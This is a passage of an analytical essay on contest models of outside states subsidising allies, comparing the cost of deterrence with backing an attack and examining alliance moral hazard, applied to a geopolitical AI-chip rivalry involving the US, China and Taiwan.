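|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0 (ally stays at peace) |
| 1.25 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0 (ally on the edge of attacking) |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 35 | 1/6 | 1 (rival stays at peace) | 3/4 |

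An outside state with a stake of 36 does best by giving its ally a subsidy of 8, whether the ally or the rival initially holds the prize. In both cases, each side buys 0.75 units of arms and the ally ends up with the prize with probability 1/2. But the rival would attack an ally that holds the prize even without the subsidy, whereas the subsidy causes the war when the rival holds it. The outside state's expected payoff rises more when its subsidy causes a war (from 0 to 10) than when it helps a defender (from 6 to 10).

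Shipments alone do not show whether a policy limits the damage of a war or causes one. An observer would also have to know who held the prize and what the two sides would have done without help.

### Why the two thresholds are so far apart

Chang, Potter and Sanders attribute the difference to each ally's starting position. A deterred challenger is already close to attacking, because its opponent buys only as many arms as it needs to deter it, so a little help is enough to start an attack. A weak defender starts far from being able to deter anyone and needs much more help.

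This is right about the defender but slightly too simple about the challenger. The rival responds to the subsidy by buying more arms, so the edge moves away as the outside state pushes its ally towards it. In the example, the first 1.25 of the subsidy all goes into keeping up with the moving edge. Starting the attack costs little because the rival stops adding arms early, when its stock has grown by only half.

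Each side's willingness to fight is roughly the value of the prize divided by that side's cost for a unit of effective arms. This ratio is V₁(1 + M)^θ for the ally and γV₂ for the rival. In this model, a party that holds the prize deters its challenger only if it is at least twice as willing to fight. The ally can therefore attack once its willingness exceeds half the rival's, but it can deter an attack only when its willingness is at least double the rival's. Without help, the ally in the example has one third of the rival's willingness, so it needs a 1.5-fold increase to become an attacker and a sixfold increase to become a safe defender.

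The 4 in the comparison between the thresholds comes from dividing 2 by 1/2. If the ally's willingness to fight rose in proportion to 1 + M, the deterrence threshold plus 1 would be four times the attack threshold plus 1. Because returns diminish (θ is below 1), the ratio is instead 4^(1/θ). In the example, θ = 1/2, so the ratio is 16, which is 36 divided by 2.25. The two stakes, 72 and 4.5, have the same ratio. The subsidies themselves, 35 and 1.25, differ by a factor of 28.

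The size of the gap therefore depends on θ. It would be close to 4 if subsidies had almost no diminishing returns, and 256 if θ were 1/4. In an AI contest, money for chips may help an ally a great deal at first and then very little, once the ally runs short of electricity or engineers to use them. That would mean a low θ and an even larger difference between the cost of protecting an ally and the cost of helping it attack. In the model, deterring an attack costs more than starting one whatever the value of θ, because two is more than a half.

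Both thresholds also assume a weak ally. An ally with more than half the rival's willingness to fight needs no subsidy to attack, and one with twice the rival's willingness needs none to defend itself. Between those points, neither side can deter the other, so whichever side lacks the prize attacks. Gershenson and Grossman call this "never ending" conflict. In their 2010 review, Chang and colleagues find that it fits the civil war in Sierra Leone from 1991 to 2002 well, where rebels and government troops both wanted the diamond mines and could expect similar profits from them. It describes great powers much less convincingly, since the United States and China are closely matched in many ways and have not gone to war over AI.

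The example suggests that partial aid can start a war. With a subsidy between 1.25 and 35, the ally no longer accepts the rival's possession of the prize, and the two fight no matter which of them holds it. An outside state that wanted peace above all would do best to send 35 if its ally held the prize and at most 1.25 if the rival did. Aid in between can improve the ally's odds, but it cannot prevent a war.

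### What the model supports

In the model, an outside state with a large enough stake can secure peace by subsidising an ally that holds the prize. With a smaller stake, it may still send aid, but the aid only improves the ally's odds in a war that happens anyway. If the rival holds the prize, an outside state with a large enough stake can use a subsidy to persuade a peaceful ally to attack. For the same two rivals, deterring an attack on the ally takes a larger subsidy than persuading the ally to attack, so it is worthwhile only for an outside state with a larger stake. Potter and Scott write that the subsidy may prevent a war on the ally's land or cause one on the opponent's.

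Chang, Potter and Sanders add that their paper is not prescriptive. It describes what an outside party would do if it cared only about its own stake and the price of the subsidy. The caution matters because "costs less" refers only to the subsidy that the outside state must send to change the ally's behaviour. It excludes deaths, retaliation and damage to the outside state's reputation, which are mainly what an American official would worry about when deciding whether to help strike a Chinese data centre.

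The players are also short-sighted. According to Chang and colleagues' 2010 review, parties in contest models of this kind usually care only about who will hold the prize in the next period, because the mathematics otherwise becomes too hard. A state in an AI contest may care much more about later periods, which would give it a reason to wait if it expects its lead to grow, or to attack now if it expects to fall behind for good. The model leaves out both reasons.

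Statistical studies of civil wars give the theory some indirect support. Potter and Scott describe work by the political scientist Patrick Regan, who studied 150 conflicts from 1944 to 1999 and found that outside help for the opposition tended to lengthen a war slightly, while early help for the government had no measurable effect on its length. They also report a study by Ibrahim Elbadawi and Nicholas Sambanis, who tried to account for the possibility that long wars attract interventions and still found that help for rebels makes wars last longer. Both findings fit a model in which backing a challenger keeps a fight going. But the studies measured how long wars lasted after they began, so they don't show whether preventing a war would have taken more aid than causing it.

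### When the rival has a backer too

Chang and Sellak extend the 2007 model from one outside state sending aid to two, one supporting the government in power and the other supporting the rebels who want to replace it. The two backers first choose their subsidies, each without seeing the other's choice. The government then arms, and the rebels arm last. Their examples include the civil wars in Syria and Afghanistan, but the same game would also describe two outside states backing opposite sides in an AI contest.

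Each backer now partly cancels the other's work. The defending ally's chance of keeping the prize depends on the ratio of the two subsidies, after adding 1 to each, and not on the size of either. Because each backer spends in proportion to its stake, that ratio ends up equal to the ratio of the two stakes. The ally's chance is then

p₁ = (V₁/2V₂)(S₁/S₂)^θ,

where S₁ is now the stake of the ally's backer and S₂ the stake of the rival's.

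In the base example, a single backer with a stake of 72 spends 35, and its ally keeps the prize in peace. If the other side has a backer with the same stake, each backer sends 5. The defending ally then keeps the prize with probability 1/6, the same as without aid, while both sides buy about two and a half times as many arms. Chang and Sellak reasonably call this kind of matched aid "socially wasteful", since the backers spend a total of 10 and change only the scale of the war.

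In the model, deterrence works only if the defender's backer has a stake at least (2V₂/V₁)^(1/θ) times that of the attacker's backer. In the example, this multiple is 36, so if the rival's backer had a stake of 10, the ally's backer would need a stake of at least 360.

Stakes this unequal are possible when one backer has little interest in the result, but unlikely when the backers compete with each other. In an AI contest between India and Pakistan, for instance, the United States and China would each care about the result partly because the other did, so their stakes would tend to rise together. If both then gave more aid, the war would be larger but each side's odds of winning would stay the same.

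## How far the model's result holds

In the invented example, a subsidy of 35 deters an attack and makes the ally certain to keep the prize, while a subsidy just above 1.25 is enough to start a war that the ally will almost surely lose. The difference between these two thresholds shrinks under a fairer comparison, and it can reverse if war harms the outside state or if that state can fight as well as pay. The new figures for the example below are calculated from the model's equations and do not appear in the 2007 paper.

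### Paying for the same chance of success

With a subsidy of 1.5, the ally attacks but has only about a 5 percent chance of winning. Few governments would pay for so small a chance. A fairer comparison is between subsidies that give the ally the same chance, *p*, of ending up with the prize.

Let *r* stand for γV₂/V₁, which is the rival's willingness to fight divided by that of an unaided ally. In the example *r* is 3. A defending ally reaches the chance *p* when (1 + M)^θ equals 2*rp*, and an attacking ally reaches it when (1 + M)^θ equals *r*/(2(1 − *p*)). Dividing one by the other gives

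(1 + M when defending)/(1 + M when attacking) = [4*p*(1 − *p*)]^(1/θ).

The term 4*p*(1 − *p*) is 1 when *p* is one half and less than 1 otherwise, so defence never requires a larger subsidy than attack for the same chance of success.

| Ally's chance of ending up with the prize | Subsidy if the ally defends | Subsidy if the ally attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 3 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 |
| 80% | about 22 | about 55 |
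| 90% | about 28 | about 224 |
| 100% | 35 | no subsidy is enough |

The attacker's costs rise so steeply because the rival always keeps some arms, which means the ally can approach certain victory but never reach it. A defender can reach it because the rival gives up at some point.

One objection is that the two allies start with different odds. A defending ally has a 1/6 chance of keeping the prize without help, while an ally that stays at peace has no chance of taking it. The ranking favours defence less if aid is judged by how much it improves these odds. Raising the chance of success by 50 percentage points takes a subsidy of 15 for a defender but only 8 for an attacker. In the example, an attacker needs a smaller subsidy than a defender for any gain between about 12 and 72 points, while a defender needs less for larger gains. Modest aid can therefore still improve an ally's odds more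 in attack than in defence, even though near-certainty takes a much smaller subsidy for an ally that already holds the prize.

### When backing an attack beats doing nothing

The 2007 paper's condition for causing a war leaves out the subsidy spent to reach the attack threshold. In the example, the condition is a stake above 4.5. If the stake is 6, the best subsidy above the threshold is about 1.7, which gives the ally a 9 percent chance of winning. That chance is worth about 0.55 to the outside state, so the state ends up about 1.2 worse off than if it had done nothing.

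To find the stake that really justifies an attack, write *u* for √(1 + M). The best subsidy for a stake D satisfies D = 4*u*³/3, and the outside state's gain over doing nothing is then

4*u*³/3 − 3*u*² + 1.

This is zero when *u* is about 2.08, or a stake of about 11.9. At that stake the outside state sends 3.3, and its ally has a 28 percent chance of taking the prize. The corrected stake is more than two and a half times the paper's, but still far below the 72 at which the outside state chooses full deterrence.

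Part of the remaining gap comes from the test for deterrence. Full protection beats doing nothing once the stake reaches 42, but the outside state doesn't choose it until 72, because between those stakes a smaller subsidy that doesn't stop the war is better value. If the outside state could choose only between full protection and no help, it would choose protection at a stake of 42, about three and a half times the stake that justifies backing an attack.

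An outside state starts sending some aid to a defender at a stake of 12 and to an attacker at 11.9, but these thresholds are close only because of the values chosen for this example. If the rival valued the prize at 6 instead of 3, the outside state would start helping a defender at a stake of 24 and an attacker only at about 58. Full deterrence would take a stake of 288. A very weak ally is therefore a poor choice to support in an offensive, although protecting it completely requires an even larger stake.

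### Losses from war and retaliation

Potter and Scott suggest adding the destruction that war causes to models like this one, which leave it out. A simple way is to assume that any war between the ally and the rival lowers the outside state's payoff by an extra amount *w*, whoever starts or wins it.

This makes deterrence more attractive, because deterrence avoids the loss. With a stake D, the best partial aid to a defender leaves the outside state with D²/144 + 1 − *w*, and full deterrence leaves it with D − 35. The outside state therefore chooses full deterrence once

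D ≥ 72 − 12√*w*.

The same loss makes backing an attack less attractive, because without the attack there would be no war. If *w* is 10, the stake needed for deterrence falls from 72 to about 34, while the stake needed to back an attack rises from 11.9 to 36. Deterrence is then worthwhile at a smaller stake than backing an attack, which reverses the paper's ranking. This assumption is not extreme, since a war loss of 10 is less than a third of the price of full deterrence.

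For the states that supply AI chips, the loss would probably be large compared with any subsidy. A war around Taiwan could stop production of most leading AI chips, and Japanese and Dutch firms would lose one of their main customers whether China or Taiwan's supporters fired first. A distant state with little trade in the region might lose much less, and the original ranking could still describe its choice.

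Retaliation differs from general war damage because a rival can aim it at the attack's sponsor. China, for example, might stop selling rare earths to a country that helped sabotage its data centres but keep selling them to others. In the model, an outside state with a stake of 36 gains 10 by backing an attack, so backing it is a mistake if the expected loss from retaliation is more than 10. With a stake of 72, the gain is about 30. A government that expects to keep its role secret may discount these losses, but secrecy is hard to maintain because the rival will have strong reason to investigate.

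### Fighting instead of paying

The outside state in the 2007 model never sends its own forces, so it can protect its ally only by making the ally stronger. A believed promise to fight could also protect the ally, with almost no transfer. In the example, the prize is worth 3 to the rival, so the rival has no reason to attack if its expected loss from intervention is more than 3, even if the ally has bought no arms. If intervention would inflict a loss of 5, the rival stays at peace when it thinks the chance of intervention is above 60 percent, and the outside state keeps the 35 it would have spent on a subsidy.

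An outside state that promises to defend its ally must bear the cost of war if the rival attacks anyway. A state with a stake of 72 gets 12 on average if it abandons its unaided ally. If its own forces could certainly save the prize, which is a generous assumption, it would fight as long as the war cost it less than 60, the difference between the two. A promise that costs 60 when it fails costs less on average than a subsidy of 35 if it fails less than about 58 percent of the time. If the war would cost more than 60, the promise would not be credible. War with a nuclear power could easily cost more than the stake is worth, so the promise, though the cheapest form of deterrence, is least available against the rivals that matter most in an AI contest.

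Garcia-Alonso, Levine and Smith (2016), in *Military aid, direct intervention and counterterrorism*, model the choice between fighting and paying an ally to fight. The enemy in their model is a terrorist group based in the ally's country, though they note that it could also be another state. The home country moves first, deciding how much to spend on its own defence and on attacking the enemy directly, and what share of the ally's military effort to pay for. The ally then chooses its effort, and the terrorists divide their attacks between the two countries. Direct intervention reduces the terrorists' resources, but it may also destabilise the ally's government, which makes terrorist attacks more likely to succeed.

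In this model, the home country intervenes directly only if its forces are a poor substitute for the ally's. If the two forces can do much the same work, paying the ally is better, because a subsidy always raises the ally's effort while intervention may reduce it. Air power and ground troops are poor substitutes, so a home country with good aircraft may both bomb the enemy and pay its ally's soldiers. A home country is also more likely to intervene if its forces are more effective than the ally's. The three economists could not solve the whole model with algebra, so they computed these results using formulas and ranges of values they chose. They stress that conflicts have no "typical" values, and their results are best read as showing which features matter.

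Poor substitution also makes deterrence much more expensive in the 2007 model, where the price rises steeply when θ is low. At a θ of 1/4, full deterrence in the example would take a subsidy of 1,295 instead of 35. An outside state that has something money cannot quickly buy, such as trained cyber operators or a satellite network, can use it directly and avoid much of the added expense. A state that can offer only money or chips would still need the larger subsidy.

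Another weakness of subsidies is that the ally may use them for a different contest, which the 2007 model assumes it won't do. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues cite the political scientist Andrew Boutton, who argues that Pakistan diverted much of the American military aid meant for fighting the Taliban to its rivalry with India. An ally with a second enemy might do the same with subsidised chips. This would raise the price of both deterrence and attack, and there is no obvious reason why it would affect one more than the other.

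### After the first round

The model ends after one contest, but in reality a rival that lost the prize would want it back. The outside state's ally would then be the weak defender, which is expensive to protect. A subsidy of 8 gives an attacking ally a 50 percent chance of taking the prize. If the outside state then stops helping and the same game repeats, the ally's chance of holding the prize after the second round is 1/2 × 1/6, or about 8 percent. Keeping a captured prize in peace would take the full subsidy of 35.

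An offensive therefore costs little partly because the spending on defence comes later. This does not apply if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, because the winner could then prevent a second round. An attack that only destroyed a data centre would also leave no prize to defend, but the rival could rebuild it, and the outside state might have to pay for another attack.

Future rounds can also reduce the subsidy needed for deterrence. In the example, an attack on the unaided ally is worth about 2.1 to the rival. Suppose the attack would also end the rival's trade with the outside state, worth 0.25 a year to the rival, and the rival values each year at 90 percent of the one before. The lost trade is then worth 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 2.25, which is enough to prevent the attack without any subsidy. The outside state would also lose from ending the trade, so the rival would have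 to believe that the outside state would accept that loss for years.

### Who arms first

In the 2007 model's equations, the defender differs from the attacker only in that it arms first. This order is reasonable for defences that take years to build and are easy to see, such as hardened data centres and air-defence batteries. It fits less well with a surprise attack, in which the attacker prepares in secret and the defender has to respond.

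If the attacker arms first, the equal-chance comparison reverses, and an 80 percent chance of success takes a subsidy of about 55 for a defending ally and 22 for an attacking one. The gap between the thresholds widens, since the ally in the example would attack without any subsidy and no subsidy to a defending ally could make the rival give up completely. The claim that an equal chance of success never takes a larger subsidy in defence therefore depends on the defender arming first, but the claim that starting a war takes less aid than preventing one holds whichever side arms first.

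*Alliances and strategic advantage in sequential-move contests* (Chang and Sellak, 2025) studies a game in which the attacker arms first. Two states face a third, and all three value the prize equally and pay the same for arms. Each state's chance of winning is its share of the total arms. The two states can arm separately, each seeking the prize for itself, or jointly, to get as much as possible for the pair. The table uses a prize worth 96, with the chances of winning calculated from the paper's arming levels.

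| Situation | Arms of each of the two states | Arms of the lone state | Chance that one of the two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three arm at once | 21.3 | 21.3 | 67% |
| Two attack, arming separately | 27 | 18 | 75% |
| Two attack, arming jointly | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| Two defend, arming separately | 18 | 36 | 50% |
| Two defend, arming jointly | 12 | 24 | 50% |

Attackers that arm separately win more often because each is also arming against the other. The extra arming leaves each with an expected payoff of 9, compared with 12 if they arm jointly and split the prize equally. Chang and Sellak conclude that an offensive works best when attackers arm separately, and a defence when defenders arm jointly.

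The two economists' conclusion about attackers follows if winning is all that matters. Their conclusion about defenders needs more care, because a lone attacker wins half the time whether the defenders arm separately or jointly. When they say that the attacker has a strategic advantage over separate defenders, they are comparing its 36 units of arms with each defender's 18 rather than with the defenders' combined 36. Joint arming helps the defenders by saving money. It reduces their combined arms from 36 to 24, again split equally, and doubles each one's expected payoff from 6 to 12. This gives allies a good reason to plan their defences together, and it suggests that the cost of protection depends partly on how well they coordinate.

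The 2025 game cannot show whether subsidised deterrence costs more than a subsidised attack, because its allies cannot transfer resources to each other. Chang and Sellak acknowledge this limit, which also weakens one of their main examples, the war in Ukraine, where much of the Western contribution has been weapons. The paper is more useful as evidence that the order of moves matters. It describes earlier work by Kjell Hausken and Vicki Bier in which a lone defender deterred every attacker if it moved first, but if the attackers moved first, the strongest drove the others out of the contest.

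### Evidence from real wars

The most direct evidence on offensive and defensive support comes from civil wars. In the undergraduate research paper *We Didn't Start the Fire*, Roberts used data from 1976 to 2009 to examine whether foreign support affects how long peace lasts after a civil war. Roberts counted a year as one of civil war if at least 1,000 people died in battle, and a war as a recurrence if it followed at least two years below that level. The data included 520 observations, each covering one country in one postwar year, and 15 recurrences.

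Roberts classed weapons and ammunition as offensive support, and other supplies and services, such as vehicles, field hospitals and repair facilities, as defensive support. Roberts used a statistical model to estimate how much each type multiplied the chance that war would resume in a given year, after allowing for national income, democracy, any earlier peace agreement and the presence of several rebel groups. When the model included both types, weapons multiplied the chance by 7.8, and defensive support reduced it by 93 percent.

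These effects are very large, but the evidence for them is thin. With only 15 recurrences and six explanatory factors, a few cases can change the result greatly. The standard error for weapons implies a 95 percent range of about 1.7 to 36 for the factor by which they multiply the risk. When Roberts left defensive support out of the model, weapons multiplied the risk by only 1.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.62). Defensive support on its own still reduced the risk by about 70 percent.

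The data have other problems. Records of foreign support were missing for many years of peace, so Roberts filled the gaps with the most recent observation. A government that received rifles in the last year of its war might count as still receiving them years later. The categories are also rough, since trucks and troop transport count as defensive even though an army can use them to advance. Outside states may also send weapons to places where they already expect more fighting, which would make weapons look more dangerous than they are. Roberts published a version of the study as *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of Civil War Recurrence* in 2014, with the same overall finding.

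Weapons sent to governments multiplied the risk of renewed war by 7.6. This does not fit easily with a simple reading of the 2007 model, because a government usually holds the prize and should be the defender. Roberts suggests that a government might use the weapons to destroy rebels during a ceasefire or to attack their bases across a border. In the 2007 model, the party that holds the prize can only wait for the other to attack. If holders can also attack, aid meant to deter a war may start one, and the two policies are much less distinct than in the model.

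Outside support matters once a war is under way. *Civil war termination* (2013) reviewed accounts of 30 randomly selected civil conflicts and found that wars commonly ended because foreign support for one side began or stopped. This fits the model's assumption that aid changes the odds, and it means aid can also shorten a war by helping one side win.

Evidence about wars between states is less direct. Chang and Sellak describe a study of military disputes from 1816 to 1992 by Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney. It found that changes in the balance between offence and defence did little to predict war across the international system, and that the distribution of power and the type of government predicted it better. The study examined military conditions in general and did not measure outside aid. Neither it nor the civil-war studies recorded how much a supporter would have had to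 spend to prevent an attack, so the central comparison in the 2007 paper remains untested.

### The claim that survives

The claim that "deterrence costs more" is defensible only if it refers to aid alone. When an ally is much weaker than its rival, it takes less aid to make the ally start a war than to deter the rival from attacking. This is true whichever side arms first, and it still holds after correcting the stake needed to back an attack.

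Once losses from war damage and retaliation are included, deterrence can be worthwhile even when too little is at stake to justify an attack. In a contest between the United States and China, those losses would probably be far larger than the price of any shipment of chips, so an outside government that took them seriously would have a strong reason to prefer deterrence.

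## Commitments that embolden an ally or are not believed

A promise to defend an ally is meant to deter the rival, but it also affects how the ally behaves. An ally that expects help in a war has less reason to avoid one. If it doubts that help will come, it may give in to the rival or attack early on its own.

### Entrapment and abandonment

Entrapment happens when a state ends up in a war that its ally caused and that it would have preferred to avoid. Abandonment happens when an ally fails to help. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, first published in 1984, Snyder (2011) treats the choice of how far to support an ally as a tension between the fears of entrapment and abandonment.

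If the United States promised unconditionally to defend Taiwan, Taiwanese leaders would worry less about abandonment and could take a harder line with Beijing, which would increase the American risk of entrapment. If Washington kept its promise vague, Taiwanese leaders would probably be more careful, but Beijing might conclude that the Americans would stay out. Taiwan might also seek safety in a deal with Beijing that covered its chip factories, in which case the United States would lose an ally when it needed one.

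Snyder points out that policy towards the rival creates a similar problem, because a government must also choose between firmness and conciliation. If Washington relaxed its chip restrictions to calm a crisis with Beijing, for example, Japan might see this as the start of an American withdrawal.

Weaker allies often fear both being drawn into a stronger ally's conflict and being abandoned. Peh, Park and Paik (2026), in *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, study how South Korea handled these fears during the nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Seoul could fear that an American attack would bring retaliation on South Korean cities, and also that an American deal with the North would ignore South Korea's interests.

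The two fears are also connected because a state that expects entrapment may abandon its ally first. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its duty of collective defence if it reasonably believes that its ally is very likely to entrap it soon and it cannot reduce that likelihood. This is a sensible moral rule, but it makes every defence promise less certain because the protector judges for itself whether the ally has been reckless.

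### An alliance as insurance

Insured drivers may take less care because someone else will pay for part of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and most scholars of alliances consider it harmful. *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) argues that moral hazard can be the reason an alliance keeps the peace. The paper compares alliance treaties to insurance policies, which state in advance how much the insurer will pay. In a 1656 treaty, for instance, Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if France was attacked, and France promised 5,000 men, 1,200 horses and artillery in return.

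One model begins with a crisis between a rival and a state that holds something the rival wants. The rival can leave things as they are or threaten war unless the holder gives up part of it. If threatened, the holder gives in or fights. Only the holder knows how much it would lose in a war, and an ally has promised it a fixed amount of aid if war comes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100 to each side and the rival demands 60 of it. The rival would win a war 40 percent of the time, and its war losses would be 100. The holder's war losses are equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. If the holder gives in, it keeps 40. If it fights without help, it gets 60 on average minus its war losses, so it fights only when those losses are below 20. The rival therefore expects resistance 20 percent of the time. It makes the threat because its expected gain is 0.2 × (40 −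 100) + 0.8 × 60 = 36.

Each unit of promised aid makes fighting more attractive to the holder. The table also includes a rival that would lose only 30 in a war.

| Aid promised in case of war | Chance that the holder fights if threatened | Value of a threat to a rival that loses 100 in war | Value of a threat to a rival that loses 30 in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 36 | 50 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 | 40 |
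| 35 | 55% | −6 | 32.5 |

A promise of 35 deters the first rival from making a threat, because the rival knows the holder is now more willing to fight. The main attraction of the arrangement is that the ally never has to deliver what it promised. A promise of 20 is worse than no promise, because the rival still makes its threat and the chance of war doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

No promise deters the second rival, because it prefers war to the status quo. Against this rival, making the holder bolder only leads to more wars. A promise of 20 leaves the holder 6 better off on average but its ally 8 worse off, because the holder now fights some wars whose losses it would not have accepted on its own.

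In general, let the prize be worth 1, and let the rival demand *x*, win with probability *q* and lose *k* by fighting. The holder's war losses are *c*, and F gives the probability that *c* is below a certain value. With promised aid *t*, the holder fights when *c* is less than *x* − *q* + *t*. Boldness can turn a rival that would otherwise make a threat into one that stays quiet if

*q* < *k* and F(*x* − *q*)(*q* − *k*) + (1 − F(*x* − *q*))*x* > 0.

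The first part means that the rival would do worse by going to war than by leaving things alone. The second means that the rival would threaten a holder that had no promise of aid.

Benson and colleagues model two states that could each face the same rival and must bargain over how much aid to promise each other. If aid can protect both, they always agree on promises large enough to prevent any threat. If it can protect neither, they form no alliance. If it can protect only one, that state still gets the promise it needs, and in return it helps the other in wars that do happen.

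The model leaves out abandonment because it assumes that all parties keep their promises and that the others know they will. It also assumes that the rival has more to lose than to gain from war, which is doubtful if the prize is a decisive lead in AI. In the example, the rival that loses 100 in a war can no longer be deterred once it values the prize at more than 250, because a 40 percent chance of winning is then worth more than the 100 it would lose. Leaders who think AI will decide the balance of power are therefore harder to deter by making an ally bolder. Aid that also made the rival more likely to lose would help, and Benson and colleagues find that alliances form more easily when their analysis allows for this effect.

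### Allies that hold each other back

A protector can also use its promise to make an ally more cautious. In *To Concede or to Resist?*, Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) model a crisis in which the protector recommends a settlement to the threatened state. If that state values the alliance highly, it may accept and make concessions to avoid war. Their statistical analysis supports this, and they conclude that allies can both deter challengers and restrain partners. A later article, *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, cites several other studies that found restraint and reports consistent evidence that defence pacts deter conflict particularly well compared with other types of alliance.

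These findings count against the idea that protection usually makes allies reckless. But they do not refute Benson and colleagues, whose argument is about what an ally does when its protector's help is certain. Restraint depends on the protector being able to withhold help. A protector could try to both protect and restrain its ally by promising to defend it against an unprovoked attack but not in a war that the ally could have avoided with a reasonable concession. But the rival may then demand more, hoping the protector will press its ally to accept.

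A protector can also restrain an ally more easily when the ally has no alternative to its help. No other state could replace the United States as Taiwan's protector, so American advice should have a lot of influence in Taipei. Israel could act without help in 2007, and it bombed Syria's reactor after Bush had recommended diplomacy. An ally with good cyber operators might similarly decide that it could disable a rival's data centre before its protector had time to object.

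### A rival that arms to look strong

Expected help can worsen a conflict even if the ally behaves well. Amegashie (2009), in *Third-Party Intervention in Conflicts and the Indirect Samaritan's Dilemma*, studies an outside state that knows its ally well but does not know how strong the ally's enemy is. The ally and its enemy fight twice. The outside state can send aid only before the second fight, perhaps because its legislature is slow to approve the money. Before deciding, the outside state sees how heavily the enemy armed for the first fight.

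Amegashie uses the same subsidy as the 2007 model of Chang, Potter and Sanders. Each unit of aid brings less benefit against a stronger rival (one that values the prize more or can arm more cheaply), so the outside state sends less when it thinks the rival is strong. In the earlier example, an outside state with a stake of 36 sends a defending ally 8 if it knows that the rival values the prize at 3. It would send 1.25 if it thought the rival valued the prize at 6, and about 4.1 if it thought both values equally likely.

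This gives the weaker rival a reason to hide its weakness. If the outside state mistakes it for the stronger one, its expected payoff in the second fight rises from 0.75 to about 1.7, so it may buy more arms in the first fight than it otherwise would. For some parameter values, both types of rival arm equally heavily, and both buy more than they would if the outside state knew the truth. The outside state then learns nothing from the arms and keeps its earlier beliefs. Neither type buys less, because that would look like weakness and lead the outside state to give the ally more aid.

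The ally knows whether its enemy is weak but cannot credibly tell the outside state. It gets more aid if the outside state thinks the enemy is weak, so it would say this even if the enemy were strong. Amegashie calls the result an indirect Samaritan's dilemma. In the ordinary version, charity makes its recipient behave badly, whereas here aid changes the behaviour of the recipient's enemy.

One remedy is for the outside state to fix its aid in advance, regardless of what happens in the first fight. If both types of rival would have armed equally heavily, this is better for the outside state and its ally, because the arms would have revealed nothing and the rival no longer gains by buying extra. If the two types would have armed differently, the outside state gives up information and may do worse. Amegashie also notes that a war may intensify just before outside help arrives, because the enemy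 is trying to deter that help. A study comparing the fighting before and after would then overstate how much the help achieved.

### Arming in secret when help is expected

In Amegashie's model, the outside state can see the rival arming. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) models secret arming. A challenger decides whether to arm, and its opponent, called the leader, then offers it a share of the prize without knowing whether it armed. If the challenger refuses, they fight. The model represents the outside state's expected help as a change in the price of arms, the odds of victory or the damage from war, rather than including that state as a player.

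Suppose the prize is worth 100. If the challenger has armed, a war destroys 30 of the prize and the challenger wins 40 percent of the time, so war is worth 28 to it. If the challenger has not armed, a war destroys only 10 and the challenger wins 20 percent of the time, so war is worth 18 to it. Arming reduces the challenger's payoff by 5. The leader can offer 28, which the challenger always accepts, or 18, which it accepts only if it has not armed.

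Neither side can settle on one choice. If the leader always offered 28, the challenger would not arm, and the leader would then do better by offering 18. But if the leader always offered 18, the challenger would arm. Both sides therefore randomize, with the challenger arming 25 percent of the time and the leader offering 18 half the time. War follows when an armed challenger is offered 18, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. This probability equals the cost of arming divided by the sum of the damage from a war with an armed challenger and the amount arming adds to the challenger's war payoff, or 5/(30 + 10).

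The table shows what different kinds of expected help or restriction do to these figures, calculated with the model's formulas.

| Change from the example | Challenger arms | Leader makes the low offer | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| War with an armed challenger destroys 20 instead of 30 | 41% | 36% | 14.7% |
| An unarmed challenger wins 25% of the time instead of 20% | 15% | 91% | 14.1% |
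| An armed challenger wins 45% of the time instead of 40% | 31% | 37% | 11.5% |
| Arming costs 8 instead of 5 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Arming costs more than 10 | never | always | never |

Outside help that limits the damage from war makes war more likely, because the challenger has more to gain by arming. Help that strengthens only an armed challenger makes war less likely. The challenger arms more often, but the leader's greater generosity more than offsets this. Help that raises the odds of victory equally for armed and unarmed challengers makes war slightly more likely.

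Making arms more expensive leads to more wars, because the leader bargains harder, until arms become so expensive that the challenger never buys them. Below that point, the price doesn't change how often the challenger arms, which depends on what the leader stands to lose from each offer. Compute controls are one way to raise the cost of arming, so mild and severe controls may have different effects.

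Meirowitz and colleagues suggest on this basis that Taiwan's discounted purchases of American weapons promote peace. The example fits their model poorly, because the model's challenger arms in secret, while major American arms sales to Taiwan are public. Secret arming describes AI better, since a government can hide how much of a data centre does military work. Their results also hold when the challenger can choose any amount of arms, if costs and benefits rise in proportion to that amount. They checked the results numerically for more complicated cases but did not prove them.

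### China, Taiwan and the United States bargaining over chips

*How does uncertainty over a critical asset with the potential to change…* (Feng, 2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University, directly models an asset whose value depends on AI. Nobody has tested its predictions on data. In the model, China makes Taiwan an offer, which could be a share of control over TSMC. If Taiwan refuses, there is a war, and the United States decides whether to join.

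China, Taiwan and the United States all care about the immediate settlement and how the asset will later change the balance of power. China wants full control, and Taiwan wants to give up nothing. The United States wants something in between, and it also gains in the long run from whatever China fails to get. American forces raise Taiwan's chance of winning, but they also make the war larger, which destroys more of the asset.

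In the first version, nobody knows how valuable the asset will become, and only Washington knows how much a war would cost the United States. Washington joins if that cost is no higher than

(*p*′ − *p*)[*y*² − (1 − *y*)²] + (*r*′*p*′ − *rp*)A.

Here *p* and *p*′ are Taiwan's chances of winning alone and with American help. A is the expected future value of the asset, and *r* and *r*′ are the shares of its future value that survive the smaller and the larger war. The American preference is *y*, which runs from 0 for China's position to 1 for Taiwan's.

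Suppose American help raises Taiwan's chance of winning from 20 to 60 percent, and that 80 percent of the asset's value survives the smaller war and 50 percent the larger one. If *y* is 0.75, the threshold is 0.2 + 0.14A. If the United States' cost of war is 0.5, it would stay out if A were 1 and join if A were 3. But if only 20 percent of the value survived the larger war, the threshold would be 0.2 − 0.04A, and more valuable chips would make the United States less willing to fight. Since chip factories are fragile, the second case deserves more attention than Feng gives it.

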